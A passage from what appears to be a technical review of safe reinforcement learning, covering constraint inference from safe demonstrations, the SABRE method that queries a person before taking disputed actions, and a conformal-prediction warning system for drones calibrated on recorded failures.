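The grid is a practical limit too. With ten features and 20 intervals for each, it would have about ten trillion cells.

### Choosing among the rules that fit

If many constraints fit, one can ask which is most likely. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the expert usually, but not always, picks high-reward paths. Under a constraint $C$, the probability of an allowed path $\xi$ with total reward $R(\xi)$ is

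$$P(\xi\mid C)=\frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{Z(C)},$$

where $Z(C)$ is the sum of $e^{R}$ over all allowed paths. Forbidding a path removes it from the sum and makes the remaining paths more probable. The best constraint therefore rules out as much probable behaviour as possible without ruling out any demonstration.

Suppose the robot in the hand-worked grid has only three options: the straight path, with a reward of -3, and detours through row A or row C, with a reward of -5 each. Without a constraint, the robot takes the row A detour with probability 0.11. Forbidding the straight path raises this to 0.5, which makes ten demonstrations of that detour about five million times as likely. Forbidding row C as well raises it to 1 and makes them another 1,024 times as likely. The 2018 method would leave row C undecided, because that detour's reward is no higher than that of the expert's route. The likelihood-based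 method counts each trip through row A as evidence that row C is forbidden, though the expert may simply prefer row A.

This reasoning would ultimately forbid everything the expert didn't do. Scobee and Sastry avoid that by adding one small constraint at a time, each time choosing the one that rules out the most probable behaviour, and stopping when the fit improves by less than a set amount. To test this, they learned the reward from people who crossed an empty space, then inferred constraints from 16 volunteers who walked around an obstacle on the floor there. The algorithm found the obstacle but missed some of its cells and wrongly marked three others. A looser stopping rule would have found more of the obstacle, at the risk of more mistakes.

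Knowing when to stop adding constraints is hard. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (2021) extends the method to actions with random outcomes. In a test with 100 simulated demonstrations, the improvement dropped off after the fourth constraint, but the fifth was also correct. The sixth wrongly marked a cell as forbidden at the edge of the area the demonstrations covered.

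### Learning the rule and the policy in turn

*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) starts from the same likelihood, and its title became the name of the field. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure as a loop. The algorithm trains a policy to maximise reward under the current constraint, then forbids places that the policy visits and the expert does not, and repeats until the policy behaves like the expert. Most of these methods assume the reward is known, because otherwise a high reward for row A could explain the detour just as well as a ban on row B.

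The loop can easily forbid too much. In the grid, the first policy goes straight along row B, and the algorithm forbids the middle. The next policy may take the detour through row C, which is as short as the expert's. The algorithm then forbids row C too, because the expert never went there. *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (2024) reduces this risk by treating the policy's runs as unlabelled instead of unsafe. It first picks the states that are most reliably unsafe, then trains a classifier on those and the demonstrations.

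Demonstrations of other tasks also help, as B3 showed in the grid. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a kitchen robot that shouldn't break plates, whether it is making toast or washing up. The method trains one policy per task and looks for a single constraint that penalises these policies as much as possible relative to the experts.

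One experiment used a simulated four-legged robot in a maze with ten tasks. The robot could walk through the walls, but with a penalty. A constraint learned from one task included walls that did not exist and would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Learning ten constraints separately and averaging them also failed. Learning one constraint from all ten tasks together approximately recovered the real walls.

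Kim and colleagues give two conditions for safety on a new task. Under the stricter one, the demonstrations determine the constraint exactly. This requires as many different optimal experts as there are state-action pairs, up to 48 for the small grid above, and the constraint must prevent each expert from earning a higher reward.

The weaker condition is that the training tasks are a large enough random sample of the tasks the robot will face. With high probability, policies trained under the learned constraint will then be nearly as safe as the experts and earn nearly as much reward. Halving the error takes about four times as many tasks. The guarantee also requires the true constraint to be among the candidates and the experts to be safe on average. It holds only on average over new tasks, so a policy could still be very unsafe on a rare one.

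The 2018 method can conclude that a shortcut is unsafe only if the expert is near-optimal. Kim and colleagues need the expert only to be safe, because they promise a policy about as safe as the expert's rather than the exact constraint. When they added random noise to the expert's actions, they no longer recovered the true constraint exactly, but the learned policy earned more reward than the expert and was just as safe.

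### Describing the safe region directly

One-class learning, which trains a classifier on examples of a single class, doesn't need the expert's objective. *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees* (Baert, Leroux and Simoens, 2023) builds a decision tree that encloses the expert's data in boxes. Each branch limits one feature, such as speed or distance to a hazard, to the ranges where the data are dense. Anything outside the boxes breaks a rule and has a cost of 1. The rules are easier for people to read than a neural network.

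A tree like this forbids everything unusual, so Baert and colleagues prune it. They train a policy under the rules and drop the ones it rarely breaks. In a simple navigation example, this reduces six rules to one that describes the area around the obstacle. But the rules that remain then depend on the policy's objective. If a rule matters only for a task the policy isn't learning, the policy has no incentive to break it, so pruning removes it.

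Baert and colleagues also justify the method with an earlier result about convex safe regions, wrongly claiming that a union of boxes is convex. Two boxes can form an L, which isn't convex, so that result doesn't guarantee safety here.

The learned rules transferred poorly between tasks. Rules learned from a robot pushing a box were too strict for reaching a goal. They cut the reward from 13.9 to 0.5, though the cost fell from 27.9 to 4.5. Rules learned from reaching a goal were too lenient for pushing a box, and the cost rose from 26.2 to 54.5.

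The results were better on recordings of German motorways. Simulated cars with the learned rules crashed and left the road less often than cars with a hand-designed reward that penalised both. But one learned rule pushes a car to the left when the lane there is clear enough. Baert and colleagues question whether this is desirable. It may only be a habit of the recorded drivers.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

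*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) shows that the constraint learned from safe demonstrations covers both the states where a failure has already happened and those from which failure is inevitable. A safe driver never hits a tree, but also never gets so close at high speed that braking can't prevent a crash. Safe demonstrations contain neither kind of state, so a method that learns only from them can't tell the two apart. The proof assumes a perfect solver and experts who visit every state from which they could stay safe.

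The learned constraint is useful for a policy on the same vehicle because it keeps the policy away from states where it is too late to act. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) builds on multi-task constraint learning to train such a safeguard. However, the constraint may be wrong for another vehicle. At 20 metres per second, a lorry that brakes at 4 metres per second squared needs 50 metres to stop, and a car that brakes twice as hard needs 25. A constraint learned from lorry drivers would make the car keep twice the distance it needs. Qadri and colleagues confirmed in simulation that a less agile vehicle leads to a larger forbidden region around the same obstacle.

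*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) drops the assumptions that all experts want the same thing and that the developer knows what they want. Its method sorts demonstrations into groups, estimates what each group values, and infers the constraints that all the groups share.

*Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) uses the central idea of the 2018 method without assuming known dynamics. The new method trains a model of the robot's movements on the demonstrations, randomly changes short stretches of the expert's actions, and uses the model to predict the results. If the predicted reward, including an estimate of later reward, is higher than the expert's, the method uses the altered stretch as an unsafe example to train a neural network.

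They prove that such a stretch must break the constraint if the expert is optimal and the predictions are exact. Otherwise, the expert could have followed it, continued safely and earned more reward. In practice, the model learns only from the expert's own steps, so it is least reliable where the altered actions lead to states the expert didn't visit.

On five simulated robot tasks, the method had 35% to 97% fewer violations than ICSDICE, an earlier method whose data included possibly unsafe runs. On one task with a four-legged robot, it had violations on 2.8 steps per 1,000, compared with 87.5 for ICSDICE. In four mazes, the overlap between the learned and true unsafe regions averaged 0.71, compared with 0.43 for ICSDICE. However, to compute this overlap, Zhang and colleagues marked the 15% of positions with the highest learned cost as unsafe for every method. The score therefore shows how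 well the network ranks positions, but not whether it can identify where the unsafe region begins.

### Trusting an expert instead of a labeller

With safe demonstrations, nobody has to cause failures or watch for them, but errors are harder to notice than they are in labels. A careless label usually conflicts with correct labels on similar runs. If an expert always avoids a harmless route, though, every demonstration is consistent with that route being forbidden, and more demonstrations only strengthen the false rule.

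An imperfect expert may also make a real rule look stricter or looser than it is. In a test of their learned movement models, Zhang and colleagues specified that the constraint was a wall and used an algorithm to estimate its position from one demonstration per robot. The true position was -3 in both cases, and the estimates were -2.98 for a running robot and -2.05 for a four-legged one. They note that the four-legged robot's demonstration fitted the conditions for optimal behaviour less well, which may explain the larger error, although they did not test this directly. The error was on the cautious side, but the method does not ensure that.

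Demonstrations also reveal little about dangers that the expert had no reason to approach. In a simulated test, Scobee and Sastry's algorithm failed to identify a forbidden diagonal move because the robot would rarely have used it even if it were allowed. A new task could make that move worthwhile, and the policy would have no rule against it. Before pruning, one-class trees make the opposite error and forbid anything unfamiliar, even when it is safe.

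A developer with even a few recorded failures can use them, for example, to flag similar states. A few labels can also settle what demonstrations leave open. On the 5×5 grid, if a person marked one of the two undecided cells safe, the other would have to be unsafe, but if they marked it unsafe, the other would need a label too.

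## SABRE, which asks before it acts

Safe demonstrations don't show whether some actions are safe, but a person could settle many of these cases by answering questions. SABRE (Safe Binary-feedback Reinforcement Learning) chooses which questions to ask and takes an action only once the answers imply that it is safe. *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2023) gives the example of a robot learning to vacuum a house. The robot shouldn't roll down the stairs, run over electrical cords or suck up the owner's belongings, even once during training. The owner will say whether an action would be safe in a given situation, but only between cleaning runs, and wants to answer few questions.

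RLSF and TraCeS also choose what to show people, based on novelty or uncertainty, but they show behavior the policy has already carried out, whereas SABRE asks about actions the robot has not yet taken.

### Acting only where all the rules agree

The developer starts with a class $\mathcal F$ of candidate safety rules. Each rule $f$ gives every action $a$ in every state $s$ a value of $+1$ for safe or $-1$ for unsafe. After some labels $D$, the rules that fit all of them form the version space,

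$$\mathcal V(D)=\{f\in\mathcal F:\ f(s,a)=y\ \text{ for every label }(s,a,y)\text{ in }D\}.$$

If every rule in the version space calls an action safe, SABRE may take it. If the rules differ, the action is disputed. The region of disagreement for action $a$ contains the states where this happens:

$$\mathrm{RD}^a(D)=\{s:\ f(s,a)\neq f'(s,a)\ \text{ for some } f,f'\in\mathcal V(D)\}.$$

When the candidate rules differ on whether an action is safe, the robot takes another action that is safe under all of them, such as standing still, and SABRE asks the owner about the disputed action after the run. Chou and colleagues reasoned similarly about unsafe grid cells, but they eliminated candidates using an expert's detours instead of a person's answers.

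### A speed limit in six questions

Suppose a car has to learn how fast it may take a bend. Its actions are the whole-number speeds from 1 to 100 km/h. Under each candidate rule, speeds up to some limit are safe and all higher speeds are unsafe. The true limit is 54 km/h, but the car starts with only one label, which marks 20 km/h as safe.

| Question | Answer | Highest speed known to be safe | Disputed speeds |
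|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | 20 | 21–100 |
| Is 60 safe? | No | 20 | 21–59 |
| Is 40 safe? | Yes | 40 | 41–59 |
| Is 50 safe? | Yes | 50 | 51–59 |
| Is 55 safe? | No | 50 | 51–54 |
| Is 52 safe? | Yes | 52 | 53–54 |
| Is 54 safe? | Yes | 54 | none |

The car never drives faster than the speed in the third column, so learning that 60 is too fast doesn't require a crash at that speed.

Always asking about the middle of the interval finds any limit in at most seven questions. SABRE instead queries the disputed actions it has come across. In this example, that would take eight or nine questions on average if the actions came in random order, and all 80 in the worst order. Bennett and colleagues suggest improving the choice of questions in future work.

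Yes-or-no answers also give less information than measurements would. Suppose someone could measure a safety margin of 24 at 30 km/h and 14 at 40 km/h. If the margin falls linearly, it reaches zero at 54 km/h, so that is the limit. Two "safe" labels at the same speeds give no information about speeds above 40 km/h.

### Exploring towards disputed states

SABRE can request labels only for states it has observed. A state may be a camera image, and nobody can list all possible images in advance, so SABRE has to explore to find the disputed states.

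To do this, it replaces the task's reward with a reward of 1 for each step in a state where some action is disputed. It then trains a policy on this reward with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. A filter can keep the policy safe by replacing any action not known to be safe with one that is. SABRE runs the policy for a batch of episodes, gets labels for the disputed actions it found, and repeats. At the end, it trains a policy on the task's reward under the same restriction.

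The set of permitted actions grows in stages, called epochs. Suppose the robot must cross a cable cover in the hall to reach the kitchen. In the first epoch, crossing is disputed, so the robot sees only the hall. Once the owner approves the crossing, the robot can enter the kitchen in the second epoch and find the hazards there. Each epoch settles roughly one more step of every safe route, so the theorem uses as many epochs as a run has steps.

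Shrinking the disputed region also limits how much reward the robot loses. Let $U$ be the highest probability, over all truly safe policies, of reaching a disputed state during a run. If a run has $H$ steps and each earns at most 1, keeping to actions known to be safe lowers expected reward by at most $HU$. With $H=100$ and $U=0.001$, the loss is at most 0.1 out of a possible 100.

### The theorem and the number of questions

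The theorem assumes that the class $\mathcal F$ contains the true rule, that every answer is correct, and that the developer knows a policy that always acts safely. It also needs a learning algorithm, used as a subroutine, that can find a nearly optimal policy with high probability for any reward and any permitted set of policies, without ever using a policy outside the set.

SABRE then takes no unsafe action, either during training or afterwards. This holds with certainty, because the true rule is always in the version space and so has to approve every action. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the final policy's expected reward is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe policy's. The number of questions, again with probability at least $1-\delta$, is at most

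$$\tilde O\Big(A\,H^2\,d_\Pi\,d_\theta^2\,d_{\mathrm{VC}}\,\log\tfrac1\varepsilon\,\log\tfrac1\delta\Big).$$

The symbol $\tilde O$ hides constants and smaller logarithmic factors. $A$ is the number of actions and $H$ the number of steps in a run. The other three quantities, all of which must be finite, measure how hard the problem is:

- $d_{\mathrm{VC}}$, the VC dimension, is the size of the largest set of state-action pairs that the rules can label in every possible combination. For speed limits it is 1, because no limit makes 60 safe and 40 unsafe.
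- $d_\theta$ bounds the disagreement coefficient. Take all rules that differ from the true one on at most a share $r$ of the states a policy visits, and find the share of states on which any of them differ from each other. The coefficient is the largest ratio of this second share to $r$. If the cases are evenly spread speeds, the limits within $r$ of the true one disagree on a stretch of length $2r$, so the coefficient is 2.
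- $d_\Pi$, the policy-cover dimension, is the number of policies needed to visit every group of states, in total, at least as often as any other safe policy does. In a problem with a finite number of states, it is at most that number.

The allowed shortfall $\varepsilon$ appears only inside a logarithm. Cutting it from 0.1 to 0.001 triples $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, while the bound on the number of runs grows at least a hundredfold. The logarithm comes from choosing the questions. With randomly drawn labels, the standard bound in *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025) is roughly $d_{\mathrm{VC}}/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the classifier's error rate. Learning a speed limit with a 1% error would take on the order of 100 random labels, compared with about seven well-chosen questions.

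### One small experiment

Bennett and colleagues tested SABRE on an artificial task with five steps, four actions and 21 hidden states. One path earned a high reward but revealed little about safety, and another earned a low reward but revealed a lot. The candidate rules were linear functions of safety features, and the true rule was one of them. To check an action, the program computed the highest and lowest scores that any rule consistent with the labels could give it. The action was safe if the lowest score was at least zero.

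In five runs of 7,000 episodes each, SABRE took no unsafe actions and ended with close to the best possible reward. A standard algorithm without a safety rule reached a similar reward but took many unsafe actions. SABRE asked about roughly 0.2% of the state-action pairs it encountered. If each step counts as four pairs, one per action, that is about 280 questions.

The theorem's bounds are far larger. For this kind of task, the bound on the number of runs exceeds $10^{20}$ before including the terms for accuracy and the complexity of the rules. The bounds show how the numbers grow, but they are too large for planning how many annotators to hire. The experiment also used PPO as its subroutine, which lacks the guarantee the theorem requires. This could lower the reward, but it doesn't affect safety, because the restriction on actions applies whatever the subroutine has learned.

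A simpler version of SABRE pursued the task's reward from the start, taking only actions known to be safe and requesting labels for disputed ones along the way. It did almost as well as SABRE and is equally safe under the same assumptions. But Bennett and colleagues could not bound the number of labels it requests, and it may learn slowly if the rewarding path reveals little about safety.

### What one wrong answer does

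Suppose the person in the speed-limit example mistakenly says that 60 is safe. SABRE then treats every speed up to 60 as safe, so the car may take the bend at 58 from now on. SABRE won't find the mistake, because it asks only about disputed speeds and 58 is no longer disputed. If it updates the disputed region after each answer, as in the experiment, it asks only where both answers are still possible, so no answer can contradict the earlier ones.

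A mistaken "no" at 40 would only make the car slow. But with more complicated rules, a mistaken "no" can be dangerous too, because it eliminates the true rule, and the remaining rules may then agree that some unsafe action is safe.

People do make such mistakes when they judge single actions. In *AURA-Eval* (2026), three annotators judged each of 84 actions by AI agents as safe or unsafe, and all three agreed on 70. Pairs of annotators agreed 89% of the time on average. When two people give opposite answers, one must be wrong, so the average error rate was at least 5.5%. At a 5.5% error rate, the chance of getting 70 answers without a mistake is about 2% if errors are independent. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) reports 85% agreement between two experts on 40 borderline actions by phone-use agents, although the experts could also choose a third label for failed actions. The experts saw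 the instruction, the earlier steps and a screenshot. A robot's owner would have to predict the physical result of an action from a camera image, which may be harder.

Some actions, such as staying outside a lane for another second, can be judged alone only if the state includes the run's history. The yes-or-no format seems sensible, since Chirra and colleagues note that it suits people better than numbers, which people give less consistently.

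Asking several people and taking the majority answer reduces random errors, but it helps least near the boundary, where people disagree. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) shows that these cases can cause trouble for any learner that asks wherever it is uncertain. *The Good, the Bad, and the Sampled* (2025), on safe classification with noisy labels, finds that even an ideal policy may have to keep testing a fixed share of cases near the boundary, in which case the questions never stop.

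### A neural network in place of the rules

The guarantee also fails if the true rule isn't among the candidates. Suppose the real limit is 54 on a dry road and 40 on a wet one, but every candidate sets a single limit for all weather. After six questions on dry days, every remaining candidate sets the limit at 54, and the car takes the wet bend at 54 without asking.

A very flexible class has the opposite problem. If the rules can produce any pattern of labels, an answer about one state gives no information about any other, and everything unlabelled stays disputed. Bennett and colleagues point this out for a common family of flexible classifiers, and a large enough neural network would have the same problem. With such a class, the robot would be safe but hardly move. They suggest allowing only rules that separate safe from unsafe cases by a minimum margin. This makes answers informative again,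 but it requires the true rule to have that margin.

A developer could also train several networks on the same labels and treat an action as safe if they all classify it as safe. Bennett and colleagues warn that this may void the guarantee. The networks are only a few of the rules that fit the data, and they can all make the same mistake in an unfamiliar state. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) tested a related substitution on two Safety Gymnasium tasks. A valid filter, which checked actions by simulating what would follow, allowed no violations, while a filter that relied on a learned estimate allowed some, though far fewer than the unfiltered methods.

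### The need for a safe fallback

*Long-Term Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*, by Wachi, Hashimoto and Hashimoto, lists the assumption of a known safe policy for every state among the weaknesses of earlier work. Standing still, for example, is safe for a vacuum cleaner but not for a car on a motorway. The assumption also affects what "safe" has to mean. A car already too close to a wall to stop has no safe action left, so the person must have labelled the earlier acceleration unsafe, even though the car hadn't hit anything yet.

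Plaut and co-workers replace the fallback with a mentor who is always available. When the program meets an unfamiliar situation, it asks, and the mentor shows it what to do. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that, in the worst case, any program that asks less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into many sections, where an answer about one doesn't help with the others. But the program can become self-sufficient if the mentor's policy comes from a class simple enough to learn and if what is safe in one situation is usually safe in similar ones.

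*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this to earning reward. Its program has no known safe policy and cannot start over, but its average reward still approaches the mentor's. If $n$ numbers describe a situation, the bound on the number of questions needed to avoid catastrophe over $T$ steps grows as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. Leaving out the other factors, the bound for a million steps is about 32,000 questions for $n=1$ and more than 500,000 for $n=10$. The mentor also has to answer immediately, whereas SABRE's questions can wait until the run is over.

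### Noisy answers and automatic ones

*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* drops the assumption that answers are correct. Its method collects answers from many people about each response and uses the share of "safe" answers to estimate the policy's margin, or how far it is from the limit. It then subtracts an allowance for error and keeps each update small enough to use up at most half of the remaining margin. The guarantee is weaker than SABRE's because it holds with high probability instead of certainty and limits only average harm. It also requires a starting policy within the limits and a known formula for how people's answers depend on the true margin.

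In a test on a small language model with simulated judges, none of SABRE's policies broke the limit during training, while 43.5% of a multiplier method's policies did. The multiplier method ended with higher helpfulness, 2.94 compared with 2.74. SABRE trained only eight parameters. Based on its settings, a full run of 300 updates would need about 157 million judgements, far more than people could supply.

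Other researchers use programs to answer the questions. *Learning Safe Flow Matching Robot Policies from Binary Feasibility Oracles* (2026) shortens a robot's planned movement until a yes-or-no check accepts it, and finds the boundary by repeated halving, much as in the speed-limit example. *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control* (2025) replaces the safety check with a prediction of whether the robot could still reverse course. This method had no false negatives in simulated tests with obstacles. Automatic checks make it practical to ask many questions, but they require a model of the robot or a test for what is unsafe, and a developer may have neither for rules that only people can judge.

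## A drone warning system built from 25 failures

Feldman and colleagues at Stanford University built a warning system that raises an alarm when a drone reaches a state similar to those in which a person stopped earlier flights in simulation. Unlike SABRE, it doesn't need a set of candidate rules that includes the true one, or a person who answers every question correctly. Its guarantee is weaker than SABRE's because it will miss some failures, but the user chooses the miss rate to allow.

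In the main experiments, a state is nine numbers that give the drone's position, orientation and velocity. The state in which the person stops a flight is a failure state, and 25 failure states are enough to build the system.

### From equal ranks to an alarm radius

The guarantee comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method based on a simple fact about ranks. Suppose someone has nine scores and draws a tenth from the same source. If the order of the draws carries no information, the tenth score is equally likely to be the smallest, the second smallest, and so on up to the largest. Statisticians call such scores exchangeable, and independent draws from one source always are. Without ties, the new score has 8 chances in 10 of being no larger than the eighth smallest of the old ones. For $N$ old scores,

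$$\Pr\big(s_{N+1}\le s_{(k)}\big)=\frac{k}{N+1},$$

where $s_{(k)}$ is the $k$th smallest old score. To make this probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, one chooses $k=\lceil (N+1)(1-\varepsilon)\rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up. The argument makes no assumption about how the scores are distributed.

The warning system scores each state by its distance from the nearest recorded failure state. It raises an alarm if this distance is at or below a radius set by conformal prediction. The usual version, split conformal prediction, would use some failures as reference points and set others aside to calibrate the radius. Splitting only 25 failures would leave few for each purpose, so Feldman and colleagues use every failure for both.

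This creates a slight mismatch, because a new failure can be close to any of 25 recorded ones, while each recorded failure has only 24 others to be close to. Full conformal prediction corrects this by adding the new state to the set before measuring the old distances, but it has to repeat the calculation for every state the drone reaches. Feldman and colleagues prove that they can leave the new state out without reducing coverage, the probability that the region contains a new failure state. Adding a state cannot lengthen the distance from an old failure to its nearest neighbour, so leaving it out cannot shrink the radius. The region may be slightly bigger than necessary.

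Suppose a drone has failed at heights of 1.0, 1.2, 1.7 and 3.0 metres, and only height matters. Their distances to the nearest other failure are 0.2, 0.2, 0.5 and 1.3 metres. For a permitted miss rate of 0.4, $k$ is $5\times0.6=3$, so the radius is the third smallest distance, 0.5 metres. The system raises an alarm between 0.5 and 2.2 metres and between 2.5 and 3.5 metres.

With 25 failures and a permitted miss rate of 0.2, $(25+1)\times0.8$ is 20.8, which rounds up to 21, so the radius is the 21st smallest distance. The theorems put the expected coverage between 0.80 and 0.88 if no two pairs of failures are the same distance apart. The proofs give a narrower range, from 21/26 to 22/26, or 0.81 to 0.85.

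### Using safe flights to reduce false alarms

A fixed radius around each failure can take in many harmless states. Feldman and colleagues therefore also use states from the flights that the person did not stop. Their improved score is

$$s(x)=\min_i\lVert x-x_i\rVert^2-\min_j\lVert x-y_j\rVert^2,$$

where the $x_i$ are failure states and the $y_j$ are safe ones. A low score is a sign of danger. Suppose two states are both 0.5 from the nearest failure, but one is 0.2 from a safe state and the other is 2 from any safe state. Their scores are $0.25-0.04=0.21$ and $0.25-4=-3.75$. Distance from failures alone would treat them alike, while the new score can flag only the second.

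The guarantee still holds because the proof works for any measure of how different two states are. The measure can give a different result from A to B than from B to A, as this one does. The cut-off is again the 21st smallest of the failures' own scores. A bad measure causes more false alarms but does not raise the expected miss rate above the permitted level.

The system can also report a number between 0 and 1 that rises as the drone's state becomes more like past failures. This number, the conformal p-value, is the smallest permitted miss rate at which the system would not flag the current state, rather than the probability of a crash.

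### From single states to whole flights

The system checks every state in a flight, which can only reduce the miss rate, although repeated checks would normally add chances for error. A failed flight always ends in a failure state, because the person stops it there. If the system raised no alarm during the whole flight, it raised none in that last state either. The probability of missing a failed flight is therefore at most the probability of missing its last state, which is at most $\varepsilon$. States within a flight depend on one another, but this doesn't affect the bound, because the last states of separate flights are independent.

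If a share $\beta$ of all flights fail and the permitted miss rate is $\varepsilon$, the share of all flights that fail without a warning is at most $\varepsilon\beta$. In the main simulation 52% of flights crashed, so with a permitted miss rate of 0.2, at most about 10% of flights should crash without a warning. A user who wants at most 5% would set $\varepsilon$ to $0.05/0.52$, or about 0.096.

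An alarm at any moment counts as a warning, even one in the last state, when it may be too late to act. Feldman and colleagues suggest stopping flights as soon as a collision looks imminent, or marking a state several steps before the failure. In *Conformal Safety Monitoring* (2025), Feldman, Harp and colleagues instead predict an aircraft's future state during flight tests and classify the predicted state.

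### How many failures it takes

The rank $k$ cannot exceed the number of failures $N$, so the permitted miss rate must be at least $1/(N+1)$. With 25 failures, the lowest miss rate the method can guarantee without flagging everything is 1 in 26, or 3.8%. The table shows how many failures each miss rate requires and roughly how many runs a person would have to watch to see that many.

| Permitted miss rate | Failures needed | Runs if 52% fail | Runs if 1% fail |
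|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 8 | 400 |
| 5% | 19 | 37 | 1,900 |
| 3.8% | 25 | 48 | 2,500 |
| 1% | 99 | 190 | 9,900 |

A different way of setting the threshold would not help much. In *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) built an earlier warning system, mainly for drivers, that starts from an existing danger score, such as the predicted distance to the nearest car. They prove that if a system uses only the order of the scores and guarantees a miss rate of at most $\varepsilon$ from $T$ recorded failures, its false alarm rate must be at least $1-(T+1)\varepsilon$. For 25 failures and a guaranteed miss rate of 1%, that is 74%. With enough failures, false alarms can be rare. In tests on real driving data and robot grasping, the rate was below 1% in many settings, usually with about 50 unsafe examples.

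A high miss rate also matters less when failures are rare. At the lowest permitted miss rate, the limit on unwarned failures is $\beta/(N+1)$. This is about 1 flight in 2,600 with 25 failures in 2,500 flights, and 1 in 50 with 25 failures in 48 flights. The limit is roughly one divided by the number of flights watched, so watching more flights lowers it even if few of them fail.

If no flight fails, there is nothing to calibrate. Feldman and colleagues remark that a policy with no failures in a large number of runs is presumably safe enough without a warning system. How safe depends on the number of runs. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of $n$ runs without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the 95% upper limit,

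$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives the exact formula for small medical trials, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes the approximation as a regulatory requirement in drug safety. After 300 flights without a failure, the failure rate could still be 1%.

### The average over datasets and the system in use

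Luo and colleagues point out an apparent contradiction. If a finished warning system catches all of the next 30 dangers, its miss rate could still be as high as 9.5% by the formula above. Establishing a rate below 5% with 95% confidence would take 59 dangers without a miss. Yet conformal prediction guarantees a 5% miss rate from only 19 failures.

Both statements are true because the test concerns one finished system, while the conformal guarantee holds on average over all the sets of failures someone might have collected. Some of those sets produce systems with a much higher miss rate.

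Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) show in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that the coverage of split conformal prediction follows a Beta distribution with parameters $k$ and $N+1-k$ if the data are independent and the scores have no ties. For 25 calibration failures ($N=25$) and the 21st smallest score ($k=21$), the mean is 0.81 and the standard deviation is 0.08. There is then a 42% chance that the system in use misses more than the permitted 20% of failures, and a 9% chance that it misses more than 30%. Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, consider this spread a serious weakness in safety-critical work and propose a guarantee for the individual system instead. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a similar correction. To be 95% confident that the system misses at most 20%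 of failures, one would use the 24th smallest score instead of the 21st, which would cause more false alarms.

These figures don't strictly apply to the drone system, which uses the same failures both as reference points and for calibration. *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (2022) shows that full conformal prediction can't guarantee coverage for a particular dataset without further assumptions. The worst results in its experiments came from unstable learning algorithms, so the nearest-neighbour version may well do better. When Feldman and colleagues generated 1,000 artificial datasets of 30 failures each, coverage mostly stayed close to the target of 0.9, and it varied less with 60 or 120 failures. But someone with only one dataset can't tell whether its coverage is well below the target.

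Luo and colleagues argue that an average is reassuring to a driver who will face at most one collision, but less so to a company with a large fleet, where several warnings could fail together. This could happen, for example, if the whole fleet shared one calibration, because an unlucky dataset would raise the miss rate in every car.

### Tests in simulation

In the first set of experiments, a simulated drone flew to the centre of a room with four obstacles. Its policy used model predictive control, which plans a short way ahead, takes the first step, then plans again. The policy had no information about the obstacles. The simulator stopped a flight when the drone hit one, so these labels came from collisions and not from a person. In an illustrative test with 25 failures and a permitted miss rate of 0.2, 50 new flights with the warning system ended without a collision, though the system raised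 many alarms.

Feldman and colleagues repeated the whole procedure 20 times, each time with 25 new failures and a test set of 500 flights. The average share of flights that crashed without a warning was at most $\varepsilon\beta$ at every permitted miss rate they tried. The same held when they scored states only by distance from failures or only by distance from safe states, but both versions raised more false alarms than the combined score. Using only distance from safe states raised false alarms because a drone that starts somewhere new may be far from every recorded flight, even if it is in no danger.

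Feldman and colleagues also compared the system with three standard classifiers: a support vector machine, a neural network and a random forest, which combines many decision trees. Ordinarily, none of these lets the user choose a miss rate. To allow this, they trained the classifiers on 15 failures and used the other 10 for split conformal calibration. A random forest that gave extra weight to the failures had about as few false alarms as the nearest-neighbour system, and the other classifiers had more. However, with 10 calibration failures the random forest cannot guarantee a miss rate below 1 in 11, while the nearest-neighbour system can guarantee one as low as 1 in 26.

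The second set of experiments used human labels and camera images. A neural network steered a drone through a gate in a simulator that renders realistic views of a real room. One researcher watched 200 flights and stopped 45 that seemed likely to miss the gate. Comparing raw images pixel by pixel works poorly, so the researchers first compressed each image to 400 numbers. They tried four compression methods and trained them only on safe flights or outside data, because using the calibration failures would have invalidated the guarantee.

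Over 20 random splits of the flights, the average miss rate stayed below the permitted rate with all four methods. Principal component analysis (a simple statistical method) and a close variant of it gave the fewest false alarms, fewer than a large pretrained image model. Each split left only 15 failures for testing, so a single split gives only a rough estimate of the true miss rate. *Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction* (2026) makes the general point that chance affects results through both the calibration data and the test data.

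### When new failures differ from old ones

The guarantee assumes that future failures come from the same distribution as the recorded ones. Let $d$ be the total variation distance between the old and new distributions of failure states, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of states. Coverage is then at least

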